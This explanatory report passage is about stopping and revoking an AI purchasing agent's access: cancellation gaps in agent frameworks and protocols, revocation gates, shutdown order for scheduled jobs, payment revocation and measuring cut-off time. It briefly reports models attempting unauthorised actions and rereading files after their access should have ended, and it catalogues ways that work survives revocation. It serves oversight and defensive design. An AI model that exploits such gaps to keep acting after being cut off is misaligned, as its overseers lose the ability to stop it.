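A second experiment better tests whether a model can keep the record itself. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 read the events in eight batches, each time seeing only the new events and their own notes so far, which were limited to 1,024 tokens. Qwen3.6 solved 57 of 96 pairs using its own notes and 94 using an exact record of the grants. Gemma 4 solved 61 with its notes and 88 with the exact record. The exact record always fitted within the same limit, so lack of space does not explain the difference.

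Some notes kept a grant but lost the earlier grant on which it depended. In other cases the model answered wrongly even though the notes were good enough. On tasks with expiring permissions, Gemma's notes passed a mechanical check in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma solved only 15 of those 30. The cases were artificial and the experiment covered only two models, so stronger models may well do better. The instructions also told the models that the exact record was complete and that their notes might not be, which could account for part of the gap.

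Even so, a firm has little reason to leave this record to an agent, since ordinary software can keep it exactly. Choi and colleagues also tested a gate that checks each proposed action against a trusted record before carrying it out. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 cases without the gate, all of which took effect, and another eight in 128 cases with the gate, which blocked them all. They did not establish how safe the gate is when its record is out of date.

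## Stopping work that is already under way

The gate in the tests by Choi and colleagues can block only actions that still have to pass through it. If the purchasing agent has already sent an order to a queue or to a supplier's system, that system may complete the order without checking the agent's credentials again. The firm could then receive a delivery it tried to prevent, even after revoking every credential.

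### Why effects arrive after revocation

Many systems check a credential when they accept a request but carry out the request later. Revoking the credential blocks new requests but doesn't stop those already accepted. The purchasing agent could therefore still have several kinds of work in progress after its credentials are revoked.

| Work left behind | Example | Why revoking the agent's token does not stop it | What does |
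|---|---|---|---|
| Queued message | An order waits for a program that forwards orders to suppliers | The forwarding program uses its own login | Removing the message, or making the program check the agent's authority again |
| Scheduled job | The nightly job reorders parts | The scheduler starts it under a service account | Disabling the schedule and the account |
| Callback | A supplier's system notifies the firm's server of a price cut, and the server places an order | The supplier's message starts the work, whether or not the agent is running | Removing the callback and refusing its messages |
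| Reservation | A supplier holds twenty laptops and will confirm the sale overnight | The supplier checked the agent's authority when it made the reservation | Cancelling before the confirmation |
| Accepted operation | A supplier is packing an order | The supplier needs nothing more from the agent | The supplier's agreement to stop |

A provider's status reports can miss work that is still under way. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, demonstrated this on Kafka, software that stores streams of messages on several servers. He paused a write request after Kafka had authorised it, deleted the permission behind it and waited until every server had applied the deletion. When he let the request continue, Kafka still wrote the message. An empty queue is also weak evidence that work has stopped, because NATS, another messaging system, can report no stored or pending messages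 even though a program that has already received a message can still publish a result.

For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that refuses new uses of the revoked permission and confirms the revocation only after earlier requests have finished. Those earlier requests still go through, but an administrator who sees the confirmation knows that no more writes will follow. The gate worked in a test deployment without holding up unrelated requests, though only for one type of write.

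### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

An agent's program can ask a server to stop work it has already accepted. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the program cancels a call to a remote server by closing the response stream, and a call to a local server by sending a notice with the call's ID. The server should then stop working on the call, but it may ignore the request if it does not recognise the call, has already finished it or cannot cancel it.

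The client gets no confirmation of whether the cancellation worked, because the server should not answer a cancelled call and the client should ignore any answer that still arrives. If the accounts server had already entered an invoice, the client could receive the confirmation and discard it. To find out what happened, a firm can have the client log late answers or check the accounts system.

A program can also report a cancellation that had no effect. With the Model Context Protocol's Ruby software kit, a request and its cancellation may be in transit to a remote server at the same time. If the cancellation arrives first, the server may ignore it because it has not yet received the request, and could then carry the request out. The calling program gets a "cancelled" error whether or not the server carries out the request.

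Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients should set a time limit on every request and cancel the request if the limit expires. An expired limit shows only that the client stopped waiting, so the work may still be running.

For longer work, MCP has a separate extension for tasks that continue in the background, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has its own cancel operation. According to Zhu and Wang, a task's status under the MCP extension may not reflect a cancellation immediately, and A2A guarantees only an attempt to cancel. They consider this design necessary because remote work may already be irreversible when the cancellation arrives.

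### What agent frameworks do after a stop

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and can cancel a run or limit how long it lasts. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether tools in six open-source frameworks could still act after the framework reported that the run had stopped.

Khan used no language model so he could test the framework alone. Each test ran a small workflow of ordinary functions in which a tool acted by writing an entry to a log. While the tool was working, Khan cancelled the run or let a deadline pass. The framework failed if the entry appeared after the calling program had learned of the cancellation or timeout. He repeated the tests in at least three separate environments and got the same results.

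Whether a running tool could be stopped often depended on how it was written. A blocking tool occupies a thread (a separate strand of the program) until it finishes, and Python cannot safely interrupt a thread from outside. An asynchronous tool pauses whenever it waits for something, and Python can cancel it at those points.

| Framework | Blocking tool acted after cancellation | Asynchronous tool acted after cancellation | Tool acted after a reported timeout |
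|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | No | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No result | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | No; it refuses to put a timeout on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI | Yes | No result | No, but it reported the timeout only after the tool had acted, past the deadline |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |

All six frameworks let at least one kind of tool act after a reported cancellation. The timeout results are harder to compare because LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan had to impose one from outside. The OpenAI framework's refusal seems the best of these behaviours because a developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

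Usually, the only action that finishes after someone presses stop is the call that was already in progress. This is a small problem if the purchasing agent was reading a catalogue, but a larger one if it was sending a $5,000 order.

Khan calls the gap "latent" in everyday use, meaning that it is severe but rarely comes into play. His evidence concerns a different failure, in which one action goes ahead while the run waits for a person to approve another. In 431 turns on a public benchmark, two models mostly carried out consequential actions one at a time, so the conditions for that failure seldom arose. He did not measure how often cancellations come too late, but he found two public complaints about the problem. A LangGraph user reported that part of a workflow did not stop when cancelled, and a LlamaIndex user reported that part of a workflow ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.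 LlamaIndex had passed Khan's timeout test, so its behaviour may depend on the configuration.

Switching to software that can recover from crashes does not necessarily ensure that cancelled work stops. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each step of a long job so that the job can survive a crash. A blocking step still acted after its cancellation unless it sent regular progress signals, because Temporal delivers cancellations only in reply to those signals. A step that sent them received the cancellation and took no further action.

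Khan's solution is to route every action through a gate outside the framework, which blocks actions from cancelled runs. The gate prevented all the failures he had measured, provided that tools had no other way to reach the outside world.

### A cancellation that succeeded and an order that still went through

Even a framework that stops its own tools perfectly cannot stop work it has passed to other systems. In Zhu and Wang's counterexample, the controller (the program that stops the agent) cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the process has exited. A remote worker then reads a queued message and completes a reservation anyway. Cancelling the task does not affect the queue, and the worker does not need the agent's token and runs outside the process that ended.

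Suppose a worker agent's authority from one source has been revoked, but it still has valid authority from another. Switching it off would interrupt legitimate work. But if the controller leaves it running, the worker might complete the order it received under the revoked authority and appear to be acting under the valid one.

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that deals with both problems in four steps.

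Each grant of authority has a version number. A central record marks the current version as retired, and the issuer stops creating or extending access under it. This step also finalizes the lists of systems to check and of messages already in transit. Work that the agent started earlier can still take effect at this stage.

To block new effects, every provider installs a barrier at the last point where it can still refuse an action, and rejects anything that relies on the retired version. Some actions may get through between the retirement and the barrier. The provider issues a receipt for each one so that nobody mistakes it for a later action.

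Each handover from one system to another has a unique number, which makes it possible to account for work in transit. The sender's record must match exactly one final record from the receiver, showing that it accepted or refused the message or that the message expired. Checking that each system's queue is empty would not be enough. The sender might check its outgoing queue just before a message enters it, and the receiver might check its incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both would correctly report an empty queue while the message was still on its way.

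The reported result is "stopped" only if every provider has supplied complete evidence. It is "not stopped" if anyone has found work that can still take effect, even if other evidence is missing. In all other cases it is "undetermined", and waiting does not change that. A tool that reported success because a provider had not replied for ten minutes would break this rule.

"Stopped" means that no work is still running under the retired authority, though some programs may still be active. A shared worker may finish its task if the system formally transfers the task to the worker's other source of authority, checks that this source is still valid, and leaves the task unchanged.

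Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and each gave the result they had specified in advance. The result was "stopped" in six cases, "not stopped" in three and "undetermined" in two. The other six were two comparison runs with cancellation alone and four checks of individual rules, such as whether the software would reopen a closed handover. The barrier held after a restart and against a process that had read the central record before the retirement. A separately written checking program confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

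These results are good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but the actions were only entries in a local record. The results do not show whether mail services, banks and suppliers could install such barriers. The guarantee holds only if every provider through which the retired authority could take effect is on the list, operates a barrier and reports truthfully.

Zhu and Wang prove that no method of checking can make up for a provider that does not take part. Suppose a supplier's system offers no way to list or block pending orders. The firm would observe the same things whether or not the system held a delayed order from the agent, so any method that returned "stopped" would sometimes be wrong.

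The purchasing firm could put barriers on its own mail, accounts and stock systems, but a supplier would probably not build one into its web shop for a single customer. If the agent could order there, the protocol would have to report "undetermined" until the supplier provided evidence. The full protocol therefore looks practical mainly within one firm, or among firms that agree to use it. An incident team could adopt the three possible answers much more easily, using a spreadsheet.

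### Ending access when each subtask ends

A firm has less to stop in an emergency if its agents lose access as soon as they no longer need it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws a coding agent's temporary access when the subtask that needed it ends.

In one example, an agent has to add an optional time limit to one source file and carry the change over to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second, PORTICO checks the request against rules written for the task and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the permitted kinds of use. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The agent may still have the file's name but can no longer open the file. The model can't cancel or extend the handle by reporting that it has finished or needs more time.

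Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. The agent completed its task in all ten runs with each system. In every run, it then tried to read the file again after the subtask had ended, which PORTICO refused and the other system allowed. In a separate test, PORTICO blocked all six attempts to write through an old handle, while the other system allowed them all.

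Such all-or-nothing scores follow from the design. They confirm that the mechanism works but do not measure how often agents misuse leftover access.

Across 42 combinations of model and task on real software projects, agents finished 31 when PORTICO controlled their access and all 42 when they kept it throughout. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to access that ended too early, rules that gave no way to renew it, and models that did not ask for it again. A similar rule for a purchasing agent might withdraw access to a supplier's account once an order is complete. If the agent lost access too early, a person would have to restore it.

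PORTICO doesn't stop a call that is already in progress. A subtask can end after PORTICO permits a write but before the write happens, so the system has to check the handle again immediately before writing. The tests avoided this problem by handling one request at a time.

### Stopping the nightly job

At 10:00 the purchasing manager tells the administrator to stop the nightly job. It next runs at 02:10, so the administrator has about sixteen hours to stop it, but last night's run may have left orders in progress.

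She should not begin by switching everything off at once. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, which deals with shutting down agents during tests, warns that stopping an agent can itself start new work. A program might be set to begin a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, and the administrator has to disable that task before she stops the agent. A sensible order for the nightly job would be:

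1. Withdraw the agent's permission to create or change scheduled jobs, so that it cannot replace what she removes.
2. Disable anything that reacts to silence or failure, such as a monitoring program that restarts the job or an automatic retry.
3. Switch off the schedule and stop any run in progress, including programs it has started. Keep a copy of the settings, which show what accounts and suppliers the job uses.
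4. Disable the service account and revoke its tokens and keys, so that a forgotten copy of the job on another server cannot log in.
5. Remove unsent orders from the outgoing queue, and find out what happened to any that the forwarding program has already picked up.
6. Ask suppliers to cancel open reservations and orders, and remove any callbacks that could place new ones.
7. Delete the schedule entry, the job's program and any saved instructions from which another agent could recreate it.

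She disables the schedule before the service account because a job that can no longer read the stock level might still place an order through a supplier's website. She clears the queue last because a working job could refill it. If the job is placing unwanted orders, however, she should immediately block its account and its route to the suppliers, then deal with the side effects.

Lu recommends that an independent verifier then check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Here the verifier could be a colleague who did not carry out the shutdown. The colleague should check again after 02:10, when a job missing from the inventory would become visible.

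The administrator cannot undo some effects. She cannot take back emails that suppliers have received, or the prices and stock levels those emails disclosed. An order that a supplier has accepted may bind the firm, and cancelling it may require the supplier's consent. Payments in progress follow the card issuer's rules. The twenty laptops are still only reserved, so a phone call before the overnight confirmation may be enough to cancel the reservation. If the supplier has not replied by evening, she should record that order as undetermined and warn the accounts department that an invoice may arrive.

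## Withdrawing an agent's power to pay

If the purchasing manager cancels the agent's virtual card, the card issuer refuses new purchases. Purchases the issuer approved earlier can still go through, and cancelling the card does not recover money already spent. The firm's options for a particular purchase depend on how far the payment has gone.

### From approval to settlement

Suppose the agent orders spare parts for 400 dollars from a supplier's web shop. The payment has four stages:

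1. Authorization. The shop's payment provider sends a request through the card network to the card issuer. The issuer checks that the card is active and within its limit, approves this one purchase and places a hold on 400 dollars. No money has moved yet.
2. Capture. The shop tells its payment provider to collect the money. Many shops wait until they ship the goods, which may take days.
3. Clearing. The payment provider sends the final record of the sale through the network, and the issuer posts the charge to the firm's account.
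4. Settlement. The issuer pays the shop's bank, which pays the shop.

| Stage reached | Who can still stop the payment | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet authorised | The firm, the issuer or the shop | Cancel the card or lower its limit |
| Authorised | The shop, by releasing the hold | Ask the shop to cancel the order |
| Captured | The shop, often only until its provider sends off the day's sales | Phone the shop at once |
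| Cleared or settled | Nobody | Ask for a refund or dispute the charge |

The issuer cannot normally take back its approval, because shops rely on it when they ship goods. If the shop captures the payment correctly and in time, the issuer generally has to pay, even if the cardholder has since closed the card. If the shop never captures the payment, the hold lapses, typically after a week to a month, depending on the network and the kind of sale.

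The cardholder can recover money already spent if the shop agrees to a refund, which is a new payment from the shop to the cardholder. Otherwise the cardholder can dispute the charge, and the issuer can ask the network to reverse it for a reason the network's rules allow, such as goods that never arrived. The shop may contest the reversal, and a decision can take weeks.

### Cancelling the card after 1,800 dollars

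When the manager cancels the purchasing agent's card, the agent has spent $1,800 of its $5,000 monthly limit. Suppliers have not yet captured $700 of that spending.

| Part of the monthly limit | Dollars | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Unspent | 3,200 | The issuer refuses new purchases |
| Authorised but not captured | 700 | Suppliers may still collect it, unless they release the hold or it lapses |
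| Captured | 1,100 | The charge stands, unless a supplier refunds it or the firm wins a dispute |

The firm will therefore pay between 1,100 and 1,800 dollars for this month, before any refunds. The manager has the most influence over the 700 dollars, and should phone those suppliers before they ship. She should also watch the statements for a few more weeks, because a shop can sometimes submit a charge without asking for authorization.

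Cancelling an agent's payment card does not cancel the orders the agent has already placed. A supplier that has accepted an order but cannot collect payment may still deliver the goods and send an invoice.

The manager should also ask the issuer to close the card without replacing it. Card networks run services that send a replacement card's number to shops that have stored the old one, so that subscriptions continue without interruption. These would include any subscriptions the agent had taken out.

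### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Anyone who has an ordinary card's number can buy almost anything up to the card's limit. Newer schemes are designed to give an agent less power from the start. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, as PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reported.

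Under AP2, a user grants authority by signing mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may pay, to whom and from which card or account. If the user is present, she approves the finished cart. If she wants the agent to buy in her absence, the procedure is as follows:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that contain her limits. She reads and signs them on a screen that no language model controls.
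2. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the list of goods and prices.
3. The agent's software signs "closed" mandates for exactly this cart, with a key that the open mandates name.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates against the limits and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandates and charges the token.

The limits can be tight. A sample purchase in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* restricts the agent to one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one shop, for at most 200 dollars, within an hour. The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends the shortest expiry that still leaves the agent time to finish.

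AP2 specifies no procedure for revoking an open mandate. It recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates, and treats managing them anywhere else as out of scope. A user who no longer trusts the agent would therefore depend on that agent's own software to withdraw the mandate. The wallet must check the signatures and limits, but AP2 does not require it to check whether the user has withdrawn the mandate. A mandate can include a link to a status list, like the one proposed for OAuth tokens, but this is also optional. Until a mandate expires, the reliable way to stop payments is to block the card or account behind it.

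A mandate's price limit applies to each purchase, so the total spent also depends on how often the agent can use the mandate. AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection (hostile instructions in text the agent reads) and treats every language model as a potential attacker. It therefore relies on ordinary code in the shopping agent to refuse to sign a second purchase unless the first was rejected. Wallets and networks may reject overlapping purchases or invalidate tokens they have already issued, but AP2 does not require this. If the code fails and the wallet does not check, a 200-dollar mandate could pay for several 200-dollar purchases.

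For repeated purchases, the user can set a total budget, which works only if someone keeps a running total. A wallet could do this for its own payments, but if the mandate allows cards from two wallets, neither would have the full total. The price limit could also be misread, because the documentation defines the maximum price in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A wallet that read cents as dollars would allow a hundred times the intended amount.

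### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payment provider Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which lets a user buy from a shop through an AI assistant. After the user approves a purchase, the shop's payment provider turns the user's card details into a payment token. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes the delegated payment single-use and gives the token a maximum amount and an expiry time. ACP's *Delegate payment* also limits the token to one merchant and one checkout session.

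This leaves little to revoke, because the token has no further use once the agent has completed the purchase, and before then the agent can cancel the checkout session. The merchant and its payment provider still handle settlement, refunds and chargebacks, so a user who wants her money back has to ask them.

Stripe's own version, the shared payment token, can last longer. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes it as a limited reference to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account. A sample token in *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows up to 10 dollars within 24 hours. Some tokens also allow repeated charges, up to a limit that resets at a set interval.

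According to *Stripe shared payment tokens*, documentation from the billing software company Orb, the agent can revoke a token, and Stripe then sends a deactivation notice. Stripe also records when and why the token was deactivated, which would help a firm calculate its cut-off time. If another company runs the agent, the user has to ask that company to revoke the token or have her bank block the card.

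Revocation may also fail to stop a payment that was confirmed earlier. Stripe defines a token's expiry as the moment after which it can no longer be used to confirm a payment. A seller might therefore still be able to capture a payment confirmed a minute before expiry, though the definition is not explicit on this.

A seller may have another way to charge the customer. *Shared payment tokens*, from the billing software maker Lago, explains that Lago uses the token only when the customer has no other payment method in Stripe. If the purchasing firm has saved a card with a seller that uses Lago, revoking the agent's token would not stop the seller from charging the next invoice to that card, so the firm would also have to remove the card.

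### Tokens from the card networks

Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on network tokens, which are substitute card numbers that the network translates into the real one during authorization. An agent can have its own token, so the issuer can suspend that token without disabling the card for everyone else. The network checks its record of the token at each authorization, so a suspension should take effect at the next purchase, but it does not undo approvals already given.

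The networks have less information to go on when a limit covers several purchases. A shop knows about its own sales and an issuer about its own cards, but PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that shops, issuers and networks do not routinely share what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has proposed shared "Intent Services" where they could register and look up a consumer's instructions, including cumulative budgets. Such a service would also be a good place to record a withdrawal. The framework is only a draft, and its comment period ended on 30 September 2026.

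American Express published a similar design on 13 October. The customer approves instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the issuer receives them before the agent buys anything. The instructions also define what the agent's payment credential can do, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. The design has no live integrations yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), so nobody knows how quickly a withdrawal would take effect in practice.

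### Stablecoin payments

Agents can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, an open protocol that lets a website answer an agent's request with a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request, and the website or an intermediary submits the signed payment to a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

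With USDC, a common stablecoin, the signed payment typically specifies the recipient, the exact amount and when it is valid, and it works only once. The payer can cancel it on the blockchain if the cancellation arrives before the payment. Settlement often takes seconds, so a person would rarely be quick enough. After settlement, only the recipient can send the money back, and there is no card issuer with whom to dispute the payment.

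An agent can normally spend no more than the balance of its wallet. If the agent signs payments through a wallet service, the firm can tell the service to stop signing. If the agent holds the wallet's private key, no issuer can delete that key, so the firm has to move the remaining money to another wallet before the agent spends it.

| Scheme | Limits | Who can withdraw the authority | When new payments stop | Left open |
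|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Price, budget, shop, goods, dates and repeats | The user, through the agent's software; the wallet or card issuer can also refuse | When the wallet or issuer refuses, or at expiry | How to revoke a mandate and who keeps the running total |
| ACP | One purchase, with a maximum price, a merchant and an expiry time | The agent's operator, by cancelling the checkout | After one purchase, at cancellation or at expiry | Refunds and disputes, which follow the merchant's arrangements |
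| Visa and Mastercard tokens | Depend on the issuer and the programme | The card issuer or the network | At the next authorization | A shared record of budgets across issuers and shops |
| x402 with USDC | Amount, recipient and period for each payment; wallet balance in total | Whoever controls the wallet | When signing stops or the wallet is empty; signed payments may still settle | Any right to a refund |

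### Stop-payment, irrevocability and refund rules

In the United States, Regulation E lets a consumer stop a preauthorized transfer from her bank account by telling the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. A preauthorized transfer is one authorized in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals, such as a monthly subscription payment. Purchases by an agent that buys whenever a price falls probably do not qualify, because they follow no regular schedule. Even if they did, the notice period would be too long to stop a payment the agent is about to make.

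Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, gives consumers no comparable right to stop a purchase in advance. It does let them dispute billing errors, including charges for goods the seller did not deliver as agreed, generally within 60 days of the statement. Few of these protections apply to the purchasing firm, because Regulation E covers only personal accounts and Regulation Z exempts most business credit. The firm relies mainly on its contract with the card issuer and the card network's dispute rules.

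Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payer can revoke a transfer that she orders herself only until her bank receives the order. She can revoke a payment that goes through the seller, such as a card purchase, only until she gives the seller her consent, which can be days before capture. She can usually revoke a direct debit until the end of the business day before the money is due. She can also withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any further payment in the series counts as unauthorised.

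These rules are written as if a person consents at a definite moment. When an agent buys under an open AP2 mandate, the user might give her consent when she signs the limits or when the agent signs the cart. If signing the limits counts as consent to each later purchase, she could lose the right to revoke before anyone knows the shop or the price. Treating the mandate as consent to a series of payments would fit better, because she could withdraw it at any time for future purchases. The directive does not specify which reading applies.

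The directive also gives a payer eight weeks to request a refund if she approved a payment through the seller without an exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably expect. An open mandate with a price range seems to meet the first condition, but a charge within her stated maximum would rarely meet the second. Businesses can agree with their bank to waive several of these rules, including those on irrevocability and this refund.

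An agent's mistaken payment does not fit well into the existing category of unauthorised payments. Under Regulation E, if a consumer gives someone the means to use her account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person no longer has her permission. The rule refers to "a person", which software is not. If courts apply it to agents by analogy, a consumer who revokes an agent's access should notify her bank, because telling only the agent's provider might leave her liable for what the agent buys afterwards.

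The signed mandates could help either side in a dispute. They support the user if the agent paid 300 dollars under a 200-dollar mandate, but if it bought the wrong spare part while staying within every limit, they show that the user permitted the purchase. AP2 leaves dispute handling to others.

American Express has promised to cover some of these mistakes in future. The agent must be registered and must have sent the customer's authenticated instructions beforehand, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. According to ABC Money, claims may also fail if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. The promise is therefore most useful when the customer gave exact instructions, which also make the agent less likely to get the purchase wrong.

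### A limit set in advance and fast revocation

A spending limit works without anyone noticing that something is wrong. For an agent that makes unwanted purchases at a steady rate, the loss is roughly

L = min(B, r × T)

Here B is the money left under the limit, r is the agent's spending per minute, and T is the exposure time, from the first unwanted purchase to the last one accepted.

Suppose the purchasing agent has 3,200 dollars left to spend and starts placing a wrong order for 100 dollars every minute. It reaches its limit after 32 minutes, so if the manager notices after an hour, the loss is the same whether the issuer takes one second or five minutes to block the card. If she notices after ten minutes, an immediate block limits the loss to about 1,000 dollars, and a block that takes five minutes limits it to about 1,500. A daily limit of 500 dollars would have reduced the loss more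 than either block.

The monthly limit of 5,000 dollars doesn't stop slow losses. An agent that wastes 20 dollars a day would never reach it, and would cost the firm about 600 dollars a month until someone revoked its card. Sudden losses can also exceed the limit, because it resets each month. An agent that goes wrong late on the last day of the month could spend the remaining 3,200 dollars before midnight and another 5,000 after it.

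With a low limit, the issuer also refuses purchases the firm wants. The manager could approve those by hand, but South warns that people who get too many such requests start to approve them by reflex. The firm might set a daily limit just above the agent's ordinary spending and require approval only for larger orders. It would still need a quick way to cancel the card, since an agent can stay within the limit and still sign the firm up for a year-long contract with a first payment of $5.

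## Measuring how fast and how completely access ends

A useful measurement of how long revocation takes needs a fixed start, a fixed end and a separate result for each access path. Without these, if the manager asks how long it took to cut off the purchasing agent, the administrator could truthfully answer "five minutes", the time she spent entering commands, even though the mail server may have kept accepting the agent's messages for another hour.

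### When the clock starts and stops

Five moments matter in a revocation:

1. The first unwanted action, at time f.
2. Detection, when a person or a monitoring program notices the problem.
3. The order to revoke, at time o.
4. The end of the commands, when the administrator has finished everything she set out to do.
5. The last action that a system accepts under the revoked authority. Each path has its own, and for path i it comes at time aᵢ.

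The two durations for path i are then

exposure time: Tᵢ = aᵢ − f

cut-off time: Dᵢ = aᵢ − o

Exposure time limits how much harm the agent can do through that path, while cut-off time measures how well the revocation works. The difference between them, o − f, is the time people took to notice the problem and decide what to do.

Completeness changes as paths close, so it needs a time too. If the firm knows of N paths and R(t) of them refuse a test at time t, completeness is

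K(t) = R(t) / N

Many security teams have a target for how quickly someone answers an alert, which covers only part of the time before the order to revoke access. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that a team can meet a five-minute target after the data is gone. Other measurements stop before access has ended. The success reply in Parecki's proposal means only that revocation has begun, and disabling an agent in Okta leaves its existing tokens valid. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* tells customers to verify that permission changes have spread before production work depends on them.

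The agent's own log can also make access appear to end sooner than it did. If the agent sends nothing after the order, the log shows no accepted actions after it, even though the mail server would have accepted the agent's token for another hour. The firm therefore has to send test requests, or probes, with the agent's old credential. Probing every ten seconds shows when access ended to within about ten seconds.

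While a path still accepts the credential, the firm knows only a minimum for its cut-off time and should record it that way, for example as "more than 90 minutes". If the firm leaves such paths out of its statistics, the average will omit the worst revocations.

### The purchasing agent's mail, minute by minute

Suppose the purchasing agent writes to a barred supplier at 9:00 and then makes 20 unwanted calls a minute to the mail server. The manager notices at 9:12. She takes eight minutes to find out what is happening, then tells the administrator to cut the agent off. The administrator takes five minutes to run the commands, the last of which revokes the mail grant. But just before that, the agent fetched a new access token that lasts 60 minutes, and the mail server checks only the token's signature and expiry time.

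| Time | Event | Minutes since the first unwanted action | Minutes since the order | Paths that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | First unwanted email | 0 | – | 0 of 7 |
| 9:12 | The manager notices | 12 | – | 0 of 7 |
| 9:20 | She gives the order | 20 | 0 | 0 of 7 |
| 9:25 | The commands are finished | 25 | 5 | 4 of 7 |
| 10:25 | The mail token expires | 85 | 65 | 5 of 7 |

On the mail path, exposure time is 12 + 8 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes and cut-off time is 5 + 60 = 65 minutes. At 20 calls a minute, the mail server allows 400 calls before the order and 1,300 after it.

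The agent might not use all of them, because the administrator has also deleted its key for the language model, so its program can no longer choose new actions. But a mailing script that the agent started earlier can run without the model, and anyone who has copied the token can use it without the model too. The calculation gives the number that the path permits, which is safer to plan with.

Now suppose the mail server looks up each token at the authorization server and keeps the answer for one minute, as Richer's standard permits. The mail server may then accept the agent until 9:26. Cut-off time falls to 6 minutes, and the number of calls after the order falls to 120.

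Exposure time also falls by 59 minutes, from 85 to 26, and 20 of the remaining 26 minutes pass before anyone gives the order. Noticing the problem twice as fast would save 6 minutes out of 85 with the 60-minute token and 6 out of 26 with the one-minute cache. The firm should therefore find out which part of its delay is longest before it spends money on shortening any part. The administrator could also revoke the mail grant first instead of last, which costs nothing and would save most of her five minutes on that path.

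### Why the slowest path matters more than the average

At 9:25 the model provider, the accounts server and the card issuer refuse the agent, and the sub-agent's token no longer works, so four of the seven paths are closed, or 57%. Mail access ends an hour later, which brings completeness to 71%. The stock database still accepts the agent's old password, and nobody has disabled the nightly job.

The agent as a whole therefore has no cut-off time yet. An agent is cut off only when its last path closes, so its cut-off time is the largest of the individual ones:

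D = max(D₁, D₂, …, D_N)

At 10:25 the firm knows only that D is more than 65 minutes. If the nightly job places an order at 2:10 the next morning, D will be at least 16 hours and 50 minutes.

An average would hide this. Suppose the first four paths each closed five minutes after the order and the mail path closed after 65. The average of the five is 17 minutes, but the agent could still send mail for another 48 minutes after that. The average also leaves out the database and the nightly job, because neither has a cut-off time to include. Averages are useful for quantities that add up, such as administrators' working hours, but they are a poor measure of access because an agent needs only one open path to do damage.

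The harm an agent can do through an access path depends on what the path allows as well as how long it stays open. Five minutes with a payment card may do more harm than an hour with permission to read a parts catalogue. A firm should therefore report the time for each path and what the agent could do through it, and use the longest time to decide when the incident is over.

### Six stages between the order and the effect

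So far each path has had one server that accepts or refuses the agent. Larger systems often put several gateways in front of their tools, and each gateway keeps its own copy of who has permission. The question of when revocation is complete then becomes harder, because different computers hold different parts of the answer. Lifei Liu, Haoran Yu and Danping Zhang deal with this case in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. They divide the route of a revocation into six stages:

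| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in a queue that survives a restart |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the notice and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden call through any gateway has taken effect during a set observation period |

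Revocation of a permission e over an observation period W counts as complete only under this condition:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g, C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

C1 to C3 do not appear in it. They show that the notice is making progress, but a notice can stop at C3.

Liu, Yu and Zhang prove that evidence from the first four stages (C0 to C3) cannot establish that a revocation is complete. Two runs of the same system can both pass these stages: the issuer records the revocation, the sender queues the notice, and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. In the first run, every gateway then refuses the agent. In the second, the connection between the receiver and one gateway fails, so the gateway keeps its old permission and lets a forbidden call through. A monitoring program that has data from only the first four stages must return the same answer for both runs, so it cannot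 confirm completion in the first without wrongly reporting it in the second.

The status messages that administrators see usually come from the early stages of revocation, so they don't by themselves confirm that access has ended. To confirm it, the firm can collect evidence from the gateways and the systems behind them. It can also rely on a stronger guarantee, such as that a gateway refuses every call once it has lost contact with its receiver, but such a gateway would also refuse legitimate agents during a network fault.

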